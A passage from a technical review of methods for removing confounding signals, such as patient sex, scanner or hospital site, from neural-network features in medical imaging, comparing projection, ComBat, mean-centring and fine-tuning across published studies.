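| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual gender | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both projections removed most of the stereotype's effect but slightly overcorrected. All the values after correction are below 1, so a stereotypically male profession then made "he" a little less likely. SPLINCE overcorrected more than LEACE in all three models. It also kept more of the factual effect, and in two of the models it made that effect stronger than it was originally.

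Another test used sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person in a profession, and the pronoun's gender either matches or contradicts the stereotype of that profession. In two of three Llama models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other projections, especially on the sentences that contradicted the stereotype. Again, a method that overcorrects would also do well on those sentences. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails when applied to a network's middle layers.

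### Effusions, drusen and digits

Müller and Berens ran the largest comparison on medical images, in 2026. They used three tasks:

- pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder;
- drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on cross-sectional images of the eye from optical coherence tomography (OCT), with artificial acquisition noise as the confounder;
- low digits (0 to 4) against high digits (5 to 9) in Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the thickness of the strokes as the confounder.

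The noise came from a filter that suppressed a narrow band of fine detail across the whole image. In all three training sets, 95% of the images had matching labels, as in the table of men and women above. The researchers trained each network five times on different parts of the data and tested it on an ordinary test set, a balanced one and a reversed one.

None of the methods was a projection. Most of them trained the encoder to produce two separate sets of features, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the confounder, by minimising

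$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2).$$

The first term measures the errors in predicting the disease from $z_1$ and the confounder from $z_2$. The second penalises dependence between $z_1$ and $z_2$, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. The benchmark compared three measures of dependence for $D$. Distance correlation is zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information they share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their distributions. The other two methods were an adversary, which penalises the encoder if a second head can predict the confounder, and rebalancing, which shows the rare groups more often during training.

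Each cell in the next three columns gives the AUROC on the balanced test set, then on the reversed one. The last column gives a simple nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting the confounder (sex, noise and stroke thickness, in that order) from the disease features, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Effusion | Drusen | Digits | Confounder recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 85, 84, 80 |
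| Rebalancing | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 67, 80, 84 |
| Adversary | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 69, 76, 59 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 61, 65, 55 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 76, 77, 64 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 54, 55, 52 |
| MINE | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 52, 53, 48 |
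| MINE, rebalanced | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 50, 54, 52 |
| MMD | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 82, 88, 72 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 60, 96, 98 |

MINE and the rebalanced version of distance correlation did best overall, and their scores changed little between the balanced and reversed sets. Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because the AUROC on the reversed sets varied by several points between training runs, and by 15 points for the unprotected drusen classifier.

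Rebalancing alone worked nearly as well for effusion and digits, although a probe could still recover stroke thickness from the digit features with 84% accuracy, slightly higher than without rebalancing.

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that MMD, as they define it, is zero when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, whether or not they are independent. It would be zero even if $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical copies of the same features. This would fit the results for the rebalanced version, where the confounder could be recovered almost completely from the disease features in two of the three tasks.

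The benefit of these methods also depended on the strength of the correlation. They helped little on digits until about 85% of the images with the confounder also had the positive label, and on drusen until about 90%. On effusion, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. At 98%, the best methods raised AUROC on the reversed drusen images by 40 to 50 percentage points. In CANDID-PTX, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, which is in the range where the benefit depended on the task. However, most of its pneumothorax images show no tube, so a classifier should be less likely to learn the shortcut than in the benchmark.

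### What the benchmark leaves open for projection

The benchmark's methods change what the encoder learns, whereas projection is applied after the encoder has been trained. For effusion, the unprotected network reached 0.79 on balanced images, compared with 0.88 for the best methods. Some of that gap may come from the head's reliance on sex, which a correction could fix. But if the encoder learned less about the lungs because sex was so useful for prediction, no projection can recover the missing information.

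The Waterbirds results are more hopeful, since with JSE the worst-group accuracy was as high at a 90% correlation as with no correlation. The encoder had evidently learned enough about the birds despite the bias. It had also been pretrained on other images, while the medical networks in the benchmark were trained from scratch. Those networks had only two features for the disease, so projecting out one direction would have left a single number. Neither result shows how well projection would work on a large pretrained X-ray encoder with hundreds of features.

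The theory does allow a prediction for LEACE. With 95% matching labels, $\beta$ is 0.90. If an effusion raises the score by two standard deviations among patients of the same sex after the projection, the AUROC would be 0.56 for ranking men with an effusion above women without one. It would be over 0.99 for ranking women with an effusion above men without one, so LEACE would look nearly perfect on the benchmark's reversed test set.

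Few medical studies have tested projection itself on data in which the correlation is reversed. Pahde and colleagues came closest, in experiments with planted artefacts, but they mostly reported average accuracy. An experiment with real chest tubes would need a balanced and a reversed test set, results for all four combinations of tube and pneumothorax, and a comparison with a head retrained on rebalanced data. It would also need far more images of tubes without pneumothorax than CANDID-PTX has.

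### Which layer to correct

Nearly all the projections in this section acted on the last layer's features. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation from Specialist Teachers* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives a reason to consider earlier layers. Boland et al. trained a teacher network on a small set of suitable images and used its intermediate features to guide a second network that learned from a large biased set. They then tested the second network on biased images, clean images and external data.

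They found that shortcuts spread over the whole image show up at different layers from shortcuts confined to a small area. Scanner noise and a chest tube might therefore need to be corrected at different depths. Pedersen and colleagues' probes on MedCLIP are consistent with this, since images with and without drains diverged only in the last few blocks.

For projection, this is a hypothesis about which layers to try, because guiding a network during training differs from removing a direction afterwards. If the correction is made at an early layer, the guarantee also no longer covers the final score, because nonlinear layers follow. A developer could compare several layers by fitting the same projection at each one and measuring accuracy in all four groups.

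### Changing how strongly the features encode the confounder

Changing the test data shows that some groups get worse predictions, but not always why. Older patients, for example, may be harder to diagnose for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training a series of networks, each with one head for the disease and another for a patient attribute such as age. Varying the strength and sign of the training signal from the attribute head made the shared features encode the attribute more strongly in some networks than in others.

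If the gap in performance between patient groups grows as the features encode the attribute more strongly, that is evidence of a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, removing the attribute is unlikely to close it. Brown and colleagues found cases of unfairness that shortcuts did not explain, and projection would have been the wrong remedy for those.

The same idea works for projection without any retraining of the encoder. The developer can subtract only a fraction $\alpha$ of the component along the estimated direction,

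$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v^\top h)\,v,$$

and measure the accuracy in each group as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. If the direction is right and the classifier uses the confounder, the gap between common and rare groups should shrink steadily. If it shrinks, vanishes and then opens up in the other direction, the full projection overcorrects. In the earlier worked example, where the original head ignored the tube, the tube's effect on the score would go from 0 to −0.23 at half strength and −0.46 at full strength, so the developer would see that every step made the classifier worse.

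## Evidence from other hospitals and scanners

Altered images and rebalanced test sets usually come from the same archive as the training data, but a hospital that buys a classifier needs to know whether it works on the hospital's own scanners and patients. Here the confounder is the site, meaning its scanner, the scanner's settings, how the site prepares images and the patients it treats.

### Leaving one hospital out

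In leave-one-site-out testing, the developer trains on all hospitals but one, tests on the remaining hospital, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test site once. This tests how well the classifier diagnoses patients at a new site. It can't test whether a probe can identify the new site, because a probe can only predict sites that supplied its training images.

The projection has the same limitation. Suppose three hospitals have the same mix of patients, and their average features are $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. A developer who has images only from the first two will estimate the direction $(1, 0)$ and project it out. The third hospital's images will still differ from the others by an average of 3 in the second feature. With five training hospitals, LEACE can remove up to four directions. If a sixth hospital's shift pointed in a random direction in the 768-dimensional feature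 space, removing those four directions would eliminate only about 0.5% of the shift's squared length. The shifts between real scanners probably overlap more than that, because many scanners differ in contrast, colour or sharpness, but the amount of overlap has to be measured.

A classifier can have a good AUROC at a held-out hospital even when a large shift remains uncorrected. A shift common to all of a scanner's images adds the same amount to every score from a linear head, so it doesn't change the ranking of those patients, but it can change which of them cross the alarm threshold.

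Some studies let the developer use unlabelled images from the new hospital to estimate its shift. This is often realistic, but it is an easier test than one in which the developer has no images from that hospital beforehand.

### Is the site signal learned?

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, examined where the site signal in brain scans comes from. The main data were MRI scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I, a public collection for autism research. Rahbar ran them through three frozen copies of SwinUNETR, a network for three-dimensional scans. One had been pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another had been pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights.

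At each of the network's five stages, Rahbar averaged the features over the whole scan and trained linear probes for site, sex, age and autism diagnosis. The score for site is balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the six sites), rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The "best other" columns give the highest of the sex, diagnosis and age scores at each stage. These scores are only roughly comparable with the site scores, because the age score is the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

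| Stage | Site, pretrained on brain MRI | Site, pretrained on CT | Site, untrained | Best other, pretrained on brain MRI | Best other, pretrained on CT | Best other, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
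| 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The untrained network recognised scanners as well as the pretrained one, so this result doesn't show that pretraining taught the network to recognise them. Untrained networks of two other designs also reached average scores of 0.92 and 0.99 at their last stage. As a second control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to a probe. The probe predicted site with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age.

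The site signal can arise without pretraining, since it was also present in the untrained network's features and in the raw image. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by choosing an encoder with cleaner pretraining data. The signal also appeared in images from six different sites in ABIDE-II, where the untrained network scored 0.88 at the last stage and the brain-pretrained one scored 0.87. Minimal preprocessing may have made the sites easier to recognise, since Rahbar did not remove the skull from the images or correct uneven brightness.

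Neither control shows whether the signal comes from the equipment or from the people scanned. Rahbar therefore removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, and the site score at the deeper stages kept at least 95% of its value. Unrecorded characteristics, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute to the signal.

The controls also help judge claims about disease. Using a single train-test split, Rahbar found that a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons for sex, age and diagnosis. Averaging over 50 splits left only one such advantage, and the two networks' uncertainty intervals overlapped in that comparison.

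Functional MRI, which records brain activity over time, gave a similar result. Site was the property most predictable from the correlations between brain regions, with a score of 0.81. After five layers of random weights, site still scored 0.36, but age could no longer be predicted. Rahbar did not test a pretrained network on these data, so the result shows only that the recordings contain information about site and that some of it remains after passing through an untrained network.

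### Removing the site from brain scans

Rahbar then removed site information from the frozen features in two ways. INLP repeatedly projects out the weights of a site classifier. ComBat, a standard method in brain imaging, adjusts the average and spread of each feature at each site while trying to keep differences due to age and the prediction target. At the last stage, INLP lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.066 and ComBat lowered it to 0.000. Both figures are for sites whose scans were available for estimating the correction.

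Removal helped little at held-out sites. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 0.580 without removal, 0.616 with ComBat and 0.626 with INLP, but neither gain was statistically significant. ComBat did better than INLP for autism, which was associated with site, because ComBat is designed to preserve information about the target. The averaged features contained little clinical information even before removal, so this experiment was unlikely to reveal a large benefit or much unintended loss of useful information.

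Segmentation was a more demanding test. Rahbar used scans from two sites to train a decoder to outline brain structures from the frozen features. Rahbar then tested the decoder on scans from four other sites using the Dice score, which measures overlap with reference outlines and is 1 when the overlap is perfect.

| Removal | Dice at the held-out sites |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
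| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.83 |

The decoder already worked well at new sites without correction, so there was little to gain from correcting it. Removing site information from all five stages nearly destroyed its ability to find small, deep structures. The score for the hippocampus fell from 0.832 to 0.004, while the score for the white matter of the cerebrum fell only from 0.892 to 0.788.

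Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry information about the site also carry information about anatomy. The comparison with random directions shows that the damage wasn't due only to the number of dimensions removed. But a random direction may account for much less of the features' variation than a site direction. The decoder was also trained on uncorrected features, so the corrected features might still contain anatomical information that it couldn't use. Retraining it on corrected features would show whether the information was lost or the decoder was poorly matched to those features.

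The decoder receives features from the earlier stages through direct connections and may barely need the last stage, so the unchanged score after correcting the last stage doesn't show that its site directions are free of anatomy either. A site probe on the last stage would have indicated successful removal, even though the decoder could still get the site signal from the other four stages.

### What ComBat leaves behind

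In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied two networks pretrained on functional MRI, BrainLM and SwiFT. Using ADHD-200, a collection from nine sites, they trained three classifiers on the frozen features, before and after ComBat, to predict the site and the diagnosis. Two were linear (linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, and logistic regression) and the third was a nonlinear SVM. The table gives percentage accuracy.

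| Features | Classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | LDA | 94.3 | 28.5 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| | Logistic regression | 93.9 | 27.2 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| | Nonlinear SVM | 89.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| SwiFT | LDA | 89.5 | 25.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 88.6 | 31.1 | 70.2 | 60.1 |
| | Nonlinear SVM | 85.1 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 65.8 |

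ComBat made the sites much harder for linear classifiers to recognise, but the nonlinear SVM still identified them more than half of the time. We would expect this from the equal-averages theorem. ComBat matches each feature's average and spread across sites, so it can leave differences in how the features vary together.

Tao and colleagues' description of diagnostic accuracy as essentially unaffected holds for BrainLM, but with SwiFT the two linear classifiers lost about ten percentage points. The classifiers may have lost a shortcut based on site, or ComBat may have removed real signs of the disorder. These explanations can't be told apart by accuracy on the same mixture of sites, but a test at a held-out site would at least show whether the lost information had been useful elsewhere.

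The site signal reflected more than the make of the scanner. One centre in Peking contributed three batches of scans made with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch formed its own cluster in BrainLM's features. Correcting only for the scanner model recorded in the image file would not remove such a difference.

### Subtracting each hospital's average

The simplest correction for a site avoids estimating a direction shared by all images. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, subtracted each hospital's average from its own features,

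$$h' = h - \mu_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ is the average at hospital $s$. This is orthogonalisation with the hospital as the confounder, since a regression on hospital labels predicts exactly these averages. It needs to know where each image came from, which is usually on record.

The task was to distinguish cancerous from normal stomach tissue on 5,036 microscope slides from five Korean hospitals. A frozen encoder computed features for small patches of each slide, and a second network, the aggregator, combined them into one prediction. The researchers tested diagnosis by leaving out one hospital at a time. They also compared mean-centring with two stronger corrections, whitening and correlation alignment (CORAL), which change the correlations between features as well as their averages.

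The researchers measured how recognisable the hospitals were with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each slide to a hospital based on the 15 slides most similar to it. The AUROC in the table is for cancer, using the researchers' own aggregator and averaged over the five held-out hospitals.

| Correction | Hospital recognised correctly | AUROC for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.8204 |
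| Mean-centring | 0.709 | 0.8274 |
| CORAL | 0.587 | 0.8144 |
| Whitening at each hospital | 0.570 | 0.8248 |

The hospital column gives accuracy, and always naming the largest hospital would score 0.52 because it supplied 52% of the slides. Accuracy exceeded this baseline by 0.39 before mean-centring and by 0.19 after, so about half of the recognisable signal remained. A measure based on the distance between the hospitals' averages fell from 35.96 to 0.54, but mean-centring subtracts those averages, so it was bound to shrink this measure.

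The two columns also come from different tests. The first column describes hospitals the developer already has slides from, because each hospital's average was computed from its own slides. Only the second involves diagnosis at a hospital whose labelled slides were left out of training.

Whitening and CORAL removed more of the hospital signal than mean-centring but gave no better diagnoses. Vanchhay and colleagues infer that the correlations left after mean-centring identify the hospital but carry no information about the task. Changing these correlations may instead have removed a source of error but also distorted some signs of cancer, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

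Even the gain of 0.0070 from mean-centring is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval, from −0.0015 to 0.0157, includes zero. A simpler aggregator, which takes the maximum over patches, gained 0.0081, and this remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Another aggregator gained nothing. When the researchers pooled the slides from all hospitals before computing the AUROC, no aggregator improved significantly.

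In the main test, $\mu_s$ for the held-out hospital came from that hospital's own unlabelled slides. In a stricter version, the researchers replaced it with the average of the four training hospitals' means, and the AUROC of their final model fell only from 0.8374 to 0.8355. They also found that using ten unlabelled slides from a new hospital gave an AUROC within 0.001 of the AUROC from using all of them. This may not show that ten slides give an accurate mean, because the AUROC hardly depended on the new hospital's mean. One would expect that if the shift moved nearly all scores at that hospital by a similar amount. To find out how many slides a hospital needs to set an alarm threshold, one would have to measure accuracy or false alarms at a fixed threshold.

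### When the new hospital has a different mix of cases

A hospital's average depends on its patients as well as its scanner. Suppose a feature averages 0 in neutrophils and 4 in lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell. If the training data has equal numbers of both, the overall average is 2, so mean-centring puts the two types at −2 and 2, with the decision threshold at 0. A new scanner adds 1 to every cell. If 90% of the cells at the new site are neutrophils, the average there is 1.4, and centring puts the neutrophils at −0.4 and the lymphocytes at 3.6. The correction has removed the scanner's effect, but it has also moved most of the cells close to the threshold.

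*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear heads to recognise five types of white blood cell in one public dataset and tested them on three others from different laboratories and microscopes. Standardising the features with the new dataset's own averages and spreads helped when the mix of cells was balanced, but lowered the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over cell types) by 0.07 to 0.08 when the mix was realistic and dominated by neutrophils.

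Their remedy first lets the original head guess each cell's type. It then averages the features within each predicted type and gives every type equal weight:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \hat\mu_c,$$

where $C$ is the set of predicted types and $\hat\mu_c$ is the average of the cells predicted to be of type $c$. In the example, correct guesses would give $(1 + 5)/2 = 3$, which puts the two types back at −2 and 2. The method also rescales the features by their spread within the predicted types.

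This raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average, and the average over 15 encoders improved in all 18 combinations of test dataset and cell mix. Using the true cell types instead of guesses would have raised it by 0.098. Some individual encoders got worse, mostly with extreme mixes. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend using more than 32 cells at a time. If the original head makes systematic errors on the new scanner, those errors carry over into the guessed averages.

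### Does a recognisable scanner predict failure?

The same blood-cell study tested whether encoders that reveal the scanner more clearly also fail more badly on new datasets. It used 79 cells of each type from each of the four datasets, so that a probe couldn't identify a dataset by its mix of cells. For each of 11 encoders, a linear probe identified the correct dataset for 99.0% to 100% of the cells. Even among cells of a single type, it was correct for at least 97.4%.

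Accuracy within the original dataset was nearly perfect for all encoders, but it dropped sharply on the other datasets. The rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the size of this drop was only about −0.09. This is weak evidence that scanner information is harmless, because the probe scores all lay within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank the encoders reliably. The result does show that a developer can't tell which encoder to trust from a high probe score alone. On one of the new datasets, the head recognised only 16% of lymphocytes with the encoder DinoBloom-B, but 82% with DINOv2-B.

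A projection gave better evidence that the heads depended on the scanner. The differences between the four datasets' averages span at most three directions. Sharma and Tapadiva projected out the top three and retrained the head on the original dataset. Macro-F1 rose by 0.063 on average on the other datasets and did not fall on the original one. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S but close to zero for BiomedCLIP. Estimating these directions required images from the datasets used for testing, though not their cell labels. The experiment therefore shows that removing known differences can help, but it did not test whether directions estimated from three scanners would work on a fourth.

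### A margin between biology and site

A pathology study found a measure that did predict a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compare two distances for each image. One is the average distance $d_{\text{bio}}$ to the five nearest images with the same biological label from other centres. The other is the average distance $d_{\text{site}}$ to the five nearest images with a different biological label from the same centre. The margin is

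$$\frac{d_{\text{site}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{site}} + d_{\text{bio}}}.$$

A positive margin means that an image is closer to the same kind of tissue from another centre than to different tissue from its own centre. At a margin of 0.20, the different tissue is 1.5 times as far away as the matching tissue. On images of breast-cancer patients' lymph nodes from two centres, the median margin of 20 pathology encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Every encoder had negative margins on some images, with the share ranging from 9% to 99%, so an encoder can have a good median and still have many vulnerable images.

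To create a shortcut, the researchers then trained linear heads on sets of images in which centre and diagnosis were first unrelated and then increasingly correlated, until one determined the other. The total numbers of images from each centre and with each diagnosis stayed the same. On balanced test images from the same centres, encoders with higher margins lost less of their above-chance accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 on the lymph nodes and 0.93 on each of two other datasets. At centres that supplied no training images, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, because the loss there also depends on how well the head transfers to new equipment.

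The margin and the blood-cell probe measure different things. A linear probe can identify a scanner from one small but consistent difference among hundreds of features, even if that difference hardly affects which images are close together. The margin compares how much site and biology affect the overall distances between images. The outcomes also differ. Grisi and colleagues measured the effect of a controlled correlation, whereas Sharma and Tapadiva measured the drop between whole datasets, which has many causes.

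At least one measure of decodability did track the margin in the pathology study. A nearest-neighbour classifier's scores for recognising the centre ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 and had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the margin, so they put the encoders in almost exactly the reverse order. The choice of probe and the spread of its scores may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

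A developer could compute the margin before and after a projection. Removing a site direction with large variation would probably raise it. But Grisi and colleagues compared encoders and did not test corrections, so even if the margin predicts which encoder is more robust, raising it by projection may not make the same encoder more robust.

### Fine-tuning on repeated scans

Fine-tuning changes the network so that it produces similar features for the same tissue on different scanners. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners. They added a small network between a frozen encoder and a classifier that predicted a mutation in the gene EGFR. They trained the added network to produce similar features for scans of the same specimen and dissimilar features for different specimens from the same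 scanner.

For each specimen, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the absolute value of their average. Across 224 test specimens, this variation fell from 0.389 to 0.121 for the encoder Phikon, but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for Gigapath. A network that gave every specimen the same score would show no variation, so accuracy matters too. The AUROC for predicting the mutation rose for all five encoders. Training on only three types of scanner still reduced the variation across all six by 27%, which suggests that some of the learned correction carries over to new equipment.

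*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applied a similar idea inside the encoder. The researchers used slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners, and kept three stains and two scanners for testing. One test used only combinations of stain and scanner that were absent from training. Given a piece of tissue from one scanner, each encoder had to find the matching piece among 256 candidates with the same stain from a different scanner. The encoders' success rates ranged from 75% to 98% before fine-tuning and were over 99% afterwards. Because the tissue was the same as in training, the test shows transfer to new combinations of stain and scanner but not to new tissue.

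All seven encoders also improved on the robustness index, which measures whether an image's neighbours share its biology or its centre. The researchers had used this index to decide when to stop training, so the improvement is not independent evidence. The results on 38 slide-classification tasks not used for that decision are more informative. The average AUROC across these tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

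Scores fell consistently on only one task, which came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. They fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. Each source code in TCGA belongs to one institution and one type of cancer, so recognising the source is enough to identify the cancer. Scores may have fallen because the encoders relied less on this shortcut or because they lost useful biological information.

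Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that their method raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. For one encoder, Phikon-v2, lymph-node images from five centres clustered by centre before fine-tuning and by tumour status afterwards, although none of those centres had supplied images for fine-tuning. But according to the 2026 study of contrastive fine-tuning, their preprint does not disclose the training data or objective, so other researchers can't repeat the procedure.

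All three studies compare fine-tuned networks with the originals, so they don't show whether a projection would have done as well. Fine-tuning can change how a network responds to a scanner in ways that no single linear correction could match. But it requires access to the encoder's weights, and how well it works on new scanners depends on the variety of scanners used in training. The contrastive methods also need repeated scans of the same specimen, which few hospitals have. Such scans could improve projection too, because the differences between them don't come from the disease.

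### Hospitals that treat different patients

In most archives, no patient appears at two sites. As with chest tubes, the difference between two hospitals' average features then mixes the scanner's effect $t$ with the disease's effect $e$:

$$\delta = t + (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,e,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are their disease rates. In the stomach study, 49% of the slides at one hospital showed cancer and 29% at another, so the difference between their averages included about a fifth of the cancer effect. Mean-centring would shift all slides at the first hospital towards normal, relative to those at the second. For a specialist cancer centre and a screening clinic, the disease's share would be much larger.

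In the extreme case, one site supplies all the patients and another all the healthy people. Tao and colleagues constructed this case from two ADHD-200 sites, and a classifier trained on SwiFT's features distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy. It was just as accurate at distinguishing the sites when both supplied only healthy people. When both sites supplied both groups, it diagnosed ADHD with 61% accuracy. In the extreme case, $\delta$ is $t + e$, and no analysis of those images alone can separate the scanner from the disease. Removing the whole difference between the sites would also remove the linear disease signal.

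If each site has some patients with the disease and some without, the developer can estimate the site's effect within each diagnosis, as task-conditional LEACE does for chest tubes. This protects information about the disease label, but the correction can still remove differences in severity, age or tissue. After mean-centring, the stomach classifiers still gave false positives at two hospitals whose normal tissue was closer in composition to tumours. The researchers attribute these errors to the tissue itself, which correcting for the scanner would not change.

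The most direct solution is to scan the same people at several sites, so that the equipment's effect can be estimated separately. A correction then need not remove the differences between people as well. Rahbar cites a functional MRI study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this and found that differences due to equipment and to whom each site had recruited were both comparable in size to the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.
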